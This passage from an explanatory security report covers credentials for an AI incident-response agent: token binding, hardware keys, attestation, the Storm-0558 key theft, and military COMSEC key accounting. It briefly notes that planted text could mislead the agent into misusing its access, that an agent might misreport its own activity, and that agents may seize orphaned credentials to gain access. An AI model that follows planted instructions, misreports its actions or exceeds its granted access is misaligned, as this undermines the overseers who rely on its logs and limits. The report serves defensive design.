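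Thieves continue to use this method successfully. From late October 2025, they used tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. Poireault (2026) reported in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed in June 2026 that a breach at a third supplier, Klue, had affected them.

### A signed proof with each request

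Proof of possession requires whoever presents a token to show control of a private key as well. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardized a form in which the proof travels with each request. For server 417 it would work like this:

1. The harness generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the harness asks the issuer for a token, it signs a proof with that key.
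3. The issuer puts a hash of the public key into the token.
4. For each request to the controller, the harness signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The controller checks the proof against both the request and the token.

The proof for the isolation request at 02:04 could look like this, with a short name in place of the real address:

```
typ:  dpop+jwt
alg:  ES256
jwk:  (the harness's public key)
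jti:  7be20c94...        (serial number of this proof)
htm:  POST               (method of the request)
htu:  network-controller/m-a93e7/isolate
iat:  1796090640         (signed at 02:04)
ath:  9d41f7...          (hash of the access token)

signature:  ...
```

The controller verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, then confirms that the key's hash matches the one recorded in the token. It also checks that the method, address and token hash in the proof match the request and that the proof is recent.

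A thief who has only the token can sign a proof with a new key pair. The signature will be valid, but the key won't match the token. In the standard's example, the thief gets a 401 "Unauthorized" response with the explanation "Invalid DPoP key binding". Sending the token without a proof also fails.

A thief is most likely to succeed with a stolen token at a service that doesn't support DPoP, which would probably ignore the hash and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Staff can test the controller by sending it a valid token with no proof, which it should reject.

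A thief might also find an old proof, for example in a gateway's log. That proof works only for the same method and address, and only for the short time the controller allows, preferably seconds or minutes. The controller can also record each proof's serial number and reject repeats, although this is harder when several servers share one address and keep separate records.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If the controller accepted every command at one address and read the machine's name from the body, a thief with a fresh proof and an administrator's token could change the target from server 417 to the command post. To prevent this, the base can put the machine and action in the address, as above, or add a hash of the body to the proof, which the standard permits.

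### A client certificate

The other standard form uses TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate, which contains its public key, and proves that it has the private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, describe how to tie a token to that certificate:

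1. The harness connects to the issuer with its certificate and asks for a token.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate into the token.
3. The harness connects to the controller with the same certificate.
4. The controller compares the certificate with the hash and refuses the request if they differ.

A thief who connects with a different certificate gets a 401 response with the code "invalid_token". Copying the harness's certificate doesn't help, because the thief can't complete the connection without the private key.

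| | Signed proof | Client certificate |
|---|---|---|
| When the harness proves it has the key | With every request | When the connection opens |
| What the proof protects | Method, address, time and token | Everything sent over the connection |
| Main practical difficulty | Both sides need code to make and check proofs | The controller must ask for a certificate before it sees the token |

Certificates seem simpler for the base, where one gateway connects to one controller. The gateway would use its own certificate and token, since the controller has no access to the certificate that the harness presented to the gateway.

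If a program that normally gets certificate-bound tokens requests one over an ordinary connection, the standard lets the issuer either return an error or issue an unbound token. The base should choose the error. Otherwise a configuration mistake could leave the agent with a bearer token, and nobody would notice because the agent would work normally.

### Keys that hardware won't release

In the Drift case, proof of possession would have helped only if the private keys had been out of the thief's reach. Keys in the same cloud storage as the tokens would probably have been stolen too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes DPoP as a way to stop the replay of stolen tokens, which is true if the thief does not also have the keys. Okta sells login software that supports DPoP.

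A hardware security module is a chip or device that generates a private key, signs data on request and never outputs the key. If the harness's key is kept in one, a thief who copies the harness's disk doesn't get the key. But an intruder's program running on the harness's machine can still request signatures, and the module can't distinguish those requests from the harness's own.

An intruder on the machine can also sign proofs in advance for later use. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer and takes them to another machine, which gets around the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, a service can require each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently supplied. A client without a current value needs an extra exchange to get one, which adds little delay on a local network.

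An intruder might instead request a new token and bind it to another key, so the base's issuer should accept only keys that staff have registered for the agent.

The next table assumes that the controller supplies such values and the issuer accepts only registered keys.

| What the intruder has | Bearer token | Bound token, key in a file | Bound token, key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied from a log | Can use it anywhere | Can't use it | Can't use it |
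| Copy of the harness's disk | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Can't use it |
| Program on the harness's machine | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Needs continued access to that machine |
| Planted text that misleads the agent | Can misuse the agent's access | Can misuse the agent's access | Can misuse the agent's access |

The last row is the same throughout because the harness signs whatever call the agent makes. Hardware does make the third row much easier to deal with, because staff can end the intruder's access by disconnecting one machine, whereas a copied key works until someone cancels it everywhere.

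### Limits on place and number of uses

Okta was a Drift customer too, and the thief tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the connection only from certain network addresses. Salesloft publishes the addresses that Drift uses, and the thief's were different. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and two belonged to commercial cloud companies.

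This is good evidence for an inexpensive control that needs no new cryptography. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Salesforce already supported the restriction and Drift had declared its addresses before the attack. Many companies skip it because, as CyberScoop reported, setting it up is often laborious and needs help from every supplier.

The list of allowed addresses has to be narrow. The thief's first logins to Cloudflare came from an address at Amazon Web Services, where Drift's own servers ran, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let them through. On the base, an intruder who already controls a machine near the harness may also have an allowed address. And if the harness moves to a backup machine at 02:10 and nobody has added that machine's address to the list, server 417 could stay connected.

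After hearing about the compromise, Okta searched its logs and found the failed attempts. A refused token may mean that someone has a copy, so on the base, the controller should report the refusal immediately and the issuer should replace the agent's token.

A one-time token can also reveal theft. Once the agent has used the token, a thief's copy is useless. If the thief uses it first, the agent's own request fails, and staff can investigate. The controller has to record which tokens it has accepted, and a retry should reuse the original request's identifier so that a lost reply doesn't look like a theft.

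### Attesting the machine

The issuer may also want to know what software is running before it gives the agent a token. Attestation supplies this evidence through a security chip, which records a hash of each program as the machine starts:

```
r1 = H(r0, startup program)
r2 = H(r1, operating system)
r3 = H(r2, harness)
```

A changed program produces a different r3, and no later program can put the old value back. To check the machine, the issuer sends its chip a random number. The chip signs the number and r3 with a key that never leaves the chip. The issuer confirms that the key belongs to one of the base's machines and that r3 has the value expected for the approved harness. It then issues a token bound to a key in the same chip.

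If a thief copies the harness to a laptop, the laptop's chip can't sign as the base's machine. If an intruder replaces the harness on the base's own machine, r3 changes after the next restart. But r3 describes the software that the machine loaded, so it stays the same when an intruder exploits a flaw in a running program or when planted text misleads the model. If an outside company runs the model, the chip on the base also provides no evidence about the model.

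Attestation can also block authorized use. Every update to the harness changes r3, and if staff forget to register the new value, the issuer will refuse an authorized agent. Staff should test each update before they rely on it at night.

### When someone copies the whole agent

An agent, unlike a nuclear weapon, is largely a collection of files, so an intruder could copy its harness, memory, tokens and any private key on the disk. Staff can also duplicate an agent by accident when they restore a backup while the original is still running or start several machines from one saved image.

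To tell the original agent from a copy, the controller needs evidence that wasn't copied, such as a signature from a hardware key. Asking the agents doesn't help, because each copy has the same memories and gives the same answers. Signed proofs don't help either if the signing key was among the copied files.

Without such hardware, the controller can still notice that an agent has split in two. It gives the agent a new ticket with each reply and accepts each ticket only once. Suppose both copies start with ticket 41:

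1. The thief's copy presents ticket 41 and receives ticket 42.
2. The original presents ticket 41.
3. The controller sees ticket 41 a second time and suspends both agents.

The controller can detect that there are two agents but can't tell which is genuine, since the thief may have acted first. The duty officer has to decide, perhaps by walking to the right machine and registering a new key there. As with one-time tokens, request identifiers keep a retry from being mistaken for a copy. This method also can't detect a thief who copies the agent and waits until the original has stopped for good, so the tickets should expire when the task ends.

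When staff copy an agent deliberately, each copy needs its own identity. Staff can leave credentials out of the saved image and have each new agent generate its own key and request its own token, so that the issuer can track how many are running. As with delegated grants, the controller should keep one shared count of isolations for all the copies.

### Lockout

A PAL locks the weapon after too many wrong codes. A thief has to be at the weapon to trigger the lock, and the country loses the use of one weapon. In software, someone far away may be able to lock out an agent without stealing anything.

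Suppose the controller identifies the agent only by the name in the request and suspends the agent for five minutes after three bad requests. An intruder who knows the name could send three bad requests every five minutes, and 18 requests would keep the agent locked out for the whole 30 minutes that the staff have to isolate server 417.

Proof of possession removes much of this problem. The controller can count only requests signed with the agent's key against the agent, and limit unsigned requests by source address. Guessing a 128-bit token is infeasible, so the controller loses little by not locking the agent when someone sends an invalid one.

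Signed requests outside the token's scope should trigger a lockout, because they suggest that the agent is misled or that an intruder is using its key in place. An intruder can still cause a lockout by planting text that makes the agent ask for the command post three times. The controller should therefore suspend only the agent, so that the duty officer can still isolate server 417 by hand. A PAL's lockout, by contrast, also stops the rightful crew from using the weapon.

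## Protecting the keys that sign credentials

Proof of possession defeats a thief who has copied someone else's token, but not one who can write new tokens. The base's token service signs every token with the same private key, and the network controller accepts any token whose signature matches the corresponding public key. An intruder with a copy of the private key could write tokens on a laptop without contacting the token service.

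### What a thief can do with a signing key

The intruder could start from the token for server 417 and rewrite it like this:

```
sub:        duty-officer-7
aud:        network-controller
exp:        (a year from now)
cnf:        (hash of the intruder's own public key)
authorization_details:
    identifier:  (every machine on the base)
    actions:     read_status, isolate, reconnect, change_settings

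signature:  (made with the stolen key)
```

The genuine token covers two combinations of machine and action and expires at 02:30, while the forged one covers all 8,000 for a year and passes all six of the controller's checks. The intruder can also prove possession, because the token contains the hash of the intruder's own key. The token service applies the ceiling on the agent's role, checks for the duty officer's approval and counts isolations per hour, but the intruder doesn't need to use that service. If staff cancel the forged token's serial number, the intruder can write another token with a new number.

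### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US government officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft.

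Microsoft runs two login systems, one for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and another, now called Entra ID, for the enterprise accounts of companies and government agencies. Each system has its own signing keys. The hackers had a consumer key, which should have worked only for consumer accounts. The dates below come from the Board and from Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

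| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the key |
| September 2018 | Microsoft begins to publish its consumer and enterprise public keys in one place |
| March 2021 | Microsoft's planned date for retiring the key passes |
| 2021 | Microsoft stops replacing consumer keys after a major outage linked to replacing them by hand |
| 2022 | Microsoft's mail system starts using the shared list of keys |
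| 15 May 2023 | Hackers enter the first mailbox that investigators know of |
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department reports suspicious activity to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft cancels the key |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft discovers that the hackers are forging tokens |

The Board doesn't explain the odd order of the last two dates. The logs went back only 30 days, so the break-in may have begun before 15 May.

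The hackers got into the mail of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They could have opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations. Microsoft thinks they limited their targets to avoid detection.

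### A lost key and a missing check

Losing the key should have exposed only consumer accounts, but a separate mistake in the mail system let the hackers reach government mail. The library that Microsoft gave its developers for verifying signatures didn't check whether a key belonged to the right login system. The documentation told developers which keys to accept for which accounts, but the mail system's developers assumed that the library checked this. As a result, the system accepted requests for government mailboxes signed with the consumer key.

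| | Mail system checks whose key signed the token | Mail system skips that check |
|---|---|---|
| Key safe | No break-in | No break-in, and nobody notices the fault |
| Key stolen | Thief can read consumer accounts | Thief can read consumer and enterprise accounts |

The check would have protected the 22 organizations from this key, but the hackers could still have read the 503 personal accounts.

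Retiring the key on time would have protected both groups, at least until the hackers stole a newer one. By 2023 Microsoft had stopped signing tokens with the key, but its services still accepted the key's signatures. Microsoft had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old.

### How the State Department noticed

The forged tokens had valid signatures, so they raised no alarm at login. The State Department noticed what the hackers did afterward. It paid for Microsoft's G5 license, which included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its security staff had used the log to learn which applications normally opened the department's mail, then written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that alerted them to anything unusual.

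Staff saw anomalies on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have looked normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. By 19 June they had found six compromised accounts, and they later found seven more.

The Commerce Department, which didn't have the license, learned of the break-in from Microsoft on 23 June. It couldn't review earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers who hadn't paid for it. Microsoft first dated the theft there to 21 June, but records it supplied later showed access from 6 June. The Board recommended that cloud companies include such logs at no extra charge.

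The investigation became easier once Microsoft identified the key, because its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every recent token signed with that key had to be a forgery. Microsoft searched its records for these tokens and worked out who the victims were.

### What is still unknown about the theft

Microsoft hasn't established how or when the hackers got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 the company published a possible explanation. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and a snapshot of its memory had captured the key. Staff had moved the snapshot to the ordinary corporate network, where Storm-0558 later controlled an engineer's account. *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, credited Microsoft with openness but found that its explanation raised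 as many questions as it answered.

Microsoft soon realized that it had no snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November but corrected its public account only in March 2024. Its leading hypothesis is still that staff mistakes let the key out of the secure environment and that the hackers found it through the engineer's account. The hackers controlled that account in 2021 because Microsoft had bought the engineer's company without noticing an infected laptop. No direct evidence connects that break-in to the key, and the logs that might have shown a connection no longer exist.

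The Board also couldn't rule out that the hackers had taken other keys, and replacing a key does little good if hackers can steal the new one the same way.

### What Microsoft has changed

Within about ten days of cancelling the key, Microsoft had replaced its other signing keys and repaired the check. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. As part of it, Microsoft promised to replace keys automatically with no human access to them, SecurityWeek reported. By September 2024 both login systems were generating and storing their token-signing keys in hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

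The module protects a stored key, and confidential virtual machines protect the software that requests signatures by keeping its memory encrypted while it runs. Microsoft announced in its April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, that it had moved its consumer signing service to these machines. By November 2025, the company had also moved about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines.

To fix the missing check, Microsoft is moving its services to one standard library that performs all the checks. The library handled 73% of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. This is good progress, but the percentage measures the share of tokens, and a thief with a stolen key can target any service that still lacks the check, as happened with one mail system in 2023.

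Microsoft also reports that it has divided "many key types" into keys with smaller reach and that it checks "critical tokens" against records of what it issued, but it gives no figures for either measure. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly there and twelve with significant progress, but its overview doesn't place the signing keys in any group. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets a goal of moving critical products to encryption that resists quantum computers by 2029. This goal also matters for signing keys, because a large enough quantum computer could work out today's private keys from the public ones.

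Outside commentators have been more positive since the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and the break-in preventable. Joyce (2024), who had served on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by the company to fix old weaknesses. A commentary by Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft's office software, praised the money and thought put into the program. But Microsoft reported the percentages itself, and neither comment is an audit. The Board had asked CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to check the big cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results, which would be better evidence.

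### Later cases

The two failures of 2023 recurred separately in 2025. In the first case, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that Microsoft's services used a little-known kind of token, called an actor token, to act for users. Mollema could obtain one in a test organization and wrap it in an unsigned token that named a user in another organization. An old directory service checked the actor token's signature but not whether the two organizations matched, so an attacker could have posed as an administrator in almost any organization that used Entra ID. Storing the keys in hardware would not have prevented this, because the attack did not require a stolen key.

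Microsoft fixed the vulnerability within days of Mollema's report in July 2025 and found no sign that anyone had abused it. That is only moderately reassuring, because issuing an actor token left no entry in the customer's logs.

In the second case, which also came to light in July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves, and copied the servers' machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these keys to sign data that it sends to a browser and expects back unchanged. With the keys, the attackers could forge data that the server would accept as its own, and so run commands on the server. Microsoft's patch fixed the original vulnerability but left the stolen keys valid, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

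Bloomberg reported that the victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile and whose laboratories design the weapons' locks. Its parent, the Department of Energy, said the breach affected only a very small number of systems, and Bloomberg's source knew of no classified information taken. The breach involved office software, not weapons or their codes.

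In October 2026 researchers found signing keys that an attacker could guess without having to steal them. They belonged to eMudhra, an Indian company that signed the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reported that eight of its private keys were weak. One was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number, so a program trying whole numbers in order would find it on the fourth guess and could then forge a certificate for any website. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), the company said a faulty script made the weak keys alongside the proper ones. eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, but browsers blocked the certificates and the company left the business.

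### Keys for the base

The base's token service should have a hardware security module generate its signing key and keep it inside. Crash snapshots then can't capture the key, and no script chooses it. An intruder who controls the token service can still request signatures from the module, so the module should keep its own count. If it has made 412 signatures and the token service has recorded only 411, someone has an unrecorded token. The Board accepts that such modules may be too slow for the largest cloud services, but the base issues only a few hundred tokens a night.

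The controller also needs its own list of what each key may sign:

| Key | What the controller accepts it for |
|---|---|
| The token service's everyday key | Reading any machine's status, isolating supply and office servers |
| The emergency key in the safe | Isolating any machine except the command post |
| The key that takes two people to use | Isolating the command post |

A thief with the everyday key could still cut off many servers, but not the command post. The key for the help desk's ticket system isn't on the list, so the controller would reject anything signed with it.

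Cloud companies already divide keys this way. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair. Amazon starts from a customer's secret and uses a chain of keyed hashes, much like a macaroon's, to derive a signing key for one day, one region and one service. Someone who steals the derived key can't recover the secret from it.

Replacing a key on schedule takes five steps:

1. The module generates a new key pair.
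2. Staff add the new public key to the controller's list.
3. The token service starts signing with the new private key.
4. Everyone waits for the last token signed with the old key to expire, which takes about 30 minutes on the base.
5. Staff remove the old public key from the controller.

Microsoft had left the fifth step undone with the 2016 key. Software should perform all five steps, as Microsoft's now does, because doing them by hand caused the outage that led the company to stop replacing keys altogether. The Board suggests replacing keys monthly, for example. If the hackers took the 2016 key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, a monthly schedule would have made it useless long before they used it.

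Logs can expose a forged token even when its signature is valid. The token service records each token it issues, the controller records each one it accepts, and any token that appears only in the controller's log is a forgery. Google goes further and, as much as possible, uses tokens that it can look up in a database of those it has issued. On the base, the token service could send each new token's serial number to the controller over a connection protected by a different key, and the controller could refuse any token not on its list. A token issued at 02:01 would then keep working after the intruder floods the token service at 02:10. If the connection failed before the serial number arrived, the controller would refuse a genuine token, and the duty officer would have to isolate server 417 by hand.

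The Board wants companies to keep logs about a signing key for as long as it is in use and at least two years afterward. Six years of logs might have shown how the hackers got Microsoft's key.

After a theft, the order of replacement changes because the staff must remove the old public key first. This also disables every genuine token signed with the old key, including the agent's. The staff can shorten the interruption by registering a spare public key with the controller in advance and keeping the matching private key in a second module. They should practice the switch during the day, time it, and then check that the controller refuses a token signed with the old key.

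The practice should include every machine that checks signatures. In the eMudhra case, Microsoft (2026) had to prepare a separate download for Windows computers that couldn't reach its update service. Its Edge browser checks for changes every 10 hours. A controller on that schedule could keep accepting the intruder's tokens from 02:10 until after midday.

### Master codes for PALs

The closest equivalent to a signing key for PALs is the master code from which headquarters can derive the codes for individual weapons. Someone who stole it could work out every code derived from it. The known precautions for PAL codes resemble those for signing keys and include encrypted storage, separate codes for separate purposes and rekeying in the field.

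A PAL can't check a code against a list of the orders that headquarters has sent. People make that check by authenticating the order separately, so a thief with the master code would still have to get past them. However, replacing PAL codes requires visiting each weapon, while the base's staff can remove a public key from the controller in seconds.

Microsoft put readiness ahead of security in managing its signing keys after its outage, and by Blair's disputed account, the Air Force did the same with the Minuteman code.

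## Accounting for credentials as the military accounts for cryptographic keys

Microsoft's services kept accepting the 2016 signing key long after its planned retirement date. The US military tries to prevent this kind of failure in its communications security (COMSEC) by making a named person answerable for each key that encrypts its messages.

### Who answers for a key

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes many of the keys, and the armed services distribute them. A national policy, a Defense Department instruction from 2021 and an NSA manual set the general rules, and each service adds its own. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) explains how this works in practice.

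A unit that needs keys has a communications security (COMSEC) account. Its commanding officer appoints a manager in writing, along with alternates who share the responsibility equally. The manager issues keys to users, such as a ship's radio room, and users sign for the keys they receive. A national glossary from CNSS, the committee that sets security policy for the government's most sensitive systems, defines accountability as a duty of an individual, who must answer for loss or misuse.

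Each key also has an accounting code, which determines how closely the service's central office of record follows it:

| Code | Form of key | Who tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | The central office, by serial number, until destruction |
| 2 | Physical | The central office, by quantity, until destruction |
| 4 | Physical | The account, by quantity, after it reports receipt |
| 6 | Electronic | The central office, until destruction |
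| 7 | Electronic | The place that generated it |

The code doesn't depend on secrecy. An unclassified item can have code 1 if the military wants to know where every copy is.

The most sensitive keys require two-person integrity, meaning nobody may be alone with them. The safe has two locks, and nobody may have both combinations. Under one U.S. Army pamphlet, staff print "RED" and "BLUE" on the safe's check sheet so that each team initials its own side. Separate rules cover the sealed authenticators that crews use to check nuclear orders, and the Navy's central office only tracks the authenticators' movements and reconciles the inventories.

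### One key from issue to destruction

The Navy manual gives USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial 18, as an example of a key's label. Suppose it belongs to a canister of tape with code 1. The letters "AA" printed on the tape mean that it contains 31 keys, one copy of each, and that each key lasts 24 hours. The canister's life would go roughly like this:

1. The NSA sends the canister to the account with a transfer report. The manager signs for it, and the central office charges the account with serial 18.
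2. The canister stays in the safe with the status "reserve". Staff count it at the inventory every six months and again whenever a new manager or commanding officer takes over.
3. The manager issues it to the radio room, which signs a local custody document. Each watch counts it when taking over from the last.
4. On the first of the month, the edition becomes "effective". Operators pull out the first day's piece of tape and load the key into the code machine.
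5. A day later that key is "superseded". An operator and a witness destroy the piece of tape and record this on a form with lines numbered 1 to 31.
6. On the first of the next month, the whole edition is superseded. The manager reports its destruction, and the central office takes serial 18 off the account.

The U.S. Army in Europe requires its units to destroy superseded keys immediately. A local commander may allow up to 72 more hours, but only if the unit has no way to destroy them after duty hours.

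If a piece of key tape goes missing, staff must report it at once to the controlling authority, the organization that decides when each edition goes in and out of use. The authority can order an emergency supersession, which moves everyone to a new edition. A manager who finds a key that isn't on the account's books must also file a possession report, which brings the key into the system.

Replacement on schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a theft. Without a schedule, leaked credentials can keep working for years, as GitGuardian's retests showed.

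### What changed when keys became electronic

Under the Electronic Key Management System, an account can generate many of its own keys with a device called a key processor. Accounts send each other encrypted keys, and a database replaces much of the paperwork. After loading certain keys into equipment, the account's manager records them as destroyed and erases the device that carried them.

It also became harder to tell copies of a key apart. In the Navy's database, only an electronic key designated "copy none, move once" has a real accounting number. Other electronic keys can have the number 0, so the records don't distinguish one copy from the next. The manual treats loading a physical key into the processor for transfer outside the command as reproduction, which requires the controlling authority's approval. Some keys that units generate on other devices have no accounting code.

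The manager still has to meet deadlines. The key that encrypts the account's own database lasts three months, and the manager has to start each replacement by hand within 92 days of the last. A manager who doesn't destroy the old version of the processor's generating rules by the fifth of the month after loading the new one commits a "practice dangerous to security", even if nothing went wrong. By 2017 the military was moving to a successor system, the Key Management Infrastructure.

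### The Walker case

In 1967 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, offered his services to the Soviet Union. According to USNI News (2014), he brought the next month's settings for the KL-47, an American code machine. The KGB already had some NSA papers from another spy, so it could tell Walker's list was genuine from its format and from the standard markings the military used to keep track of its documents.

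According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services had planned for the loss of code machines, assuming that an enemy who captured one still couldn't read American messages without the key lists. PALs rely on the same reasoning. When North Korea seized the spy ship Pueblo in January 1968, the Soviets gained access to the KW-7, the most widely used American code machine, and Walker was supplying them with the keys.

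The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* identifies Walker and Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was also a Navy communications specialist, as the ring's key members. Walker's brother and son also belonged to it. The KGB paid Walker about $1 million over almost 20 years. Asked how he had got away with it for so long, Walker said that Kmart "has better security than the Navy", according to The Independent. The investigation began in November 1984 with a phone call from his estranged wife, Barbara, not with an audit, according to FBI Studies (2015). The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

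Laura Heath, an Army major, gives a better explanation in her master's thesis on one of the systems that Walker compromised, the broadcast that carried orders to ships at sea. According to the abstract, reprinted in Whitecaps (2005), far too many people had access to the keys, background investigations were cursory, and the audits could not "even in theory" detect illicit copying.

An inventory checks whether the original key list is in the safe. It doesn't reveal that someone has photographed the list, because the original still has its serial number, all its pages and the right signatures. The ring was active for about 17 years, so at two inventories a year there would have been about 34, and all of them could have found nothing missing.

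Replacing keys on a schedule limited the damage only a little. The Soviets needed a new key list for each period, so Walker had to keep stealing, and each theft risked exposing him. But an old key still decrypts old messages, so the Soviets could record radio traffic and read it when the list arrived. Intercepting broadcasts and decrypting them at home also left no trace on any American system.

An access token stops working when it expires, whereas an expired cipher key still decrypts messages recorded while it was in use. A thief also has to present a stolen token to the network controller, which can record when and from where it was used. Accounting for tokens can therefore include every use, which the Navy's accounting for key lists could not. This advantage doesn't extend to keys that decrypt stored files, which a thief can use without being detected, as the Soviets did with the key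 lists Walker sold them.

Two-person integrity is the COMSEC rule most directly aimed at copying, because the second person might notice the first photographing a key. On the base, it would mean that no one could display the administrator's password or export a key alone. It wouldn't help if the two people were working together, and Walker had recruited others.

### A register for the base

The base can keep a register with a row for each credential. This is how the row for the token that lets the agent isolate server 417 would look at 02:05. The officer's name is invented.

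| Owner | Agent | Purpose | Issuer | Expires | Last use | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lt. Ortega (duty-officer-7) | incident-agent | Read status of server 417 and isolate it | base-token-service | 02:30 | 02:04, isolate, from the harness's machine | Cancel serial c41f09e2 at the token service; if it is down, suspend the agent at the controller |

The register contains the token's serial number but not the token, so a copy of the register gives a thief no access. The register does show which agents have access to what, so the base should still restrict who can read it.

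The owner has to be a person, because an agent can't answer for a loss. For a 30-minute token, the duty officer is the obvious choice. A credential that lasts for months needs an owner who is expected to stay that long, and a new owner if that person leaves. The Navy's inventory of cryptographic keys at each change of manager is a good model for this handover. The outgoing owner and the successor would review the credentials together, and the successor would accept each one or have it cancelled.

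The last-use column should come from the controller's log, since an agent could report its own activity wrongly. Three kinds of entry should prompt a question:

- The token was used after its task ended.
- It was used from a machine other than the harness's.
- Nobody has used a long-lived credential for months.

The third rule needs exceptions. The emergency key in the safe should normally go unused, so software that cancelled every idle credential would remove it before someone needed it. The Navy handles the same problem by giving some keys a contingency status, which means the unit keeps them for particular conditions or plans. The base could mark the emergency key the same way and test it on a schedule.

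An inventory of credentials should start at the controller, whereas a military inventory starts at the safe. Copies of a password might be anywhere, but the controller has a list of the accounts and signing keys it accepts, which staff can compare with the register. The account for the old maintenance password that the agent might find in a backup would be on the controller's list but missing from the register, like a cryptographic key that isn't on the books. If nobody claims the account, staff should remove it. If nobody knows what it does, they can first disable it for an hour in the daytime, see what stops working, and delete it if nothing does.

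### Current guidance and surveys

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper about a possible project to apply identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

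NIST drew on those comments for an August blog post, *Back to the Future*. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It warns that people often let agents use their personal logins, so nobody can tell who did what, and that an agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody looks after, and use them to gain more access. Agents that run on someone's own computer under that person's account make a central register harder to keep. The post mentions that many vendors are building agent registries but doesn't specify what a registry should contain.

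In September, NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). A second blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth 2026), followed in October. The NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the agent project, is still collecting comments on it, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). There is therefore plenty of advice, but NIST has not finished a guideline for agents' credentials.

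Recommendations from CISA and partner agencies address registers more directly. According to Enterprise Security Tech, they ask organizations to keep a trusted registry of all active agents and warn about "orphaned agents" that have broad permissions and no clear owner.

Defense rules are strict about cryptographic keys but don't apply the same system to ordinary software credentials. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon security checklist from June, in which inspectors check for a current letter appointing the custodian. A related item requires written procedures and inspection reports. These items cover communications security (COMSEC) accounts, not the tokens and passwords that programs use. A base could therefore pass them even if an agent's settings file contained an administrator password with no assigned owner.

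Surveys seldom count such credentials directly, so it is hard to say how common they are. Attribit ID cites a secondhand figure that only 23% of organizations have a formal strategy for managing agents' identities, but an organization without one may still know who owns its keys. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, head of the security company Orchid, describes a typical way the problem develops. An agent that helps new employees get started connects to the personnel, payroll and ticketing systems, each through a token, a key, a service account or a borrowed human account. The company approves the agent, but nobody reviews the accounts behind it.

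Katmor would record the owner and purpose, the tools the agent can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its behavior. The base's register should also include effective authority. The effective authority of the token in the table matches its purpose exactly. The administrator's password might be meant to "isolate infected servers", but it authorizes every action on every machine. Reviewers should start with the rows where purpose and effective authority differ most.

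### Numbers, speed and receipts

The military's system works with small numbers. If the base's agent gets 200 tokens a night, the register gains 73,000 rows a year, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than 2,400 hours. Software has to write those rows. Few tokens are alive at any moment, though. With 30-minute tokens spread over an eight-hour night, the average is

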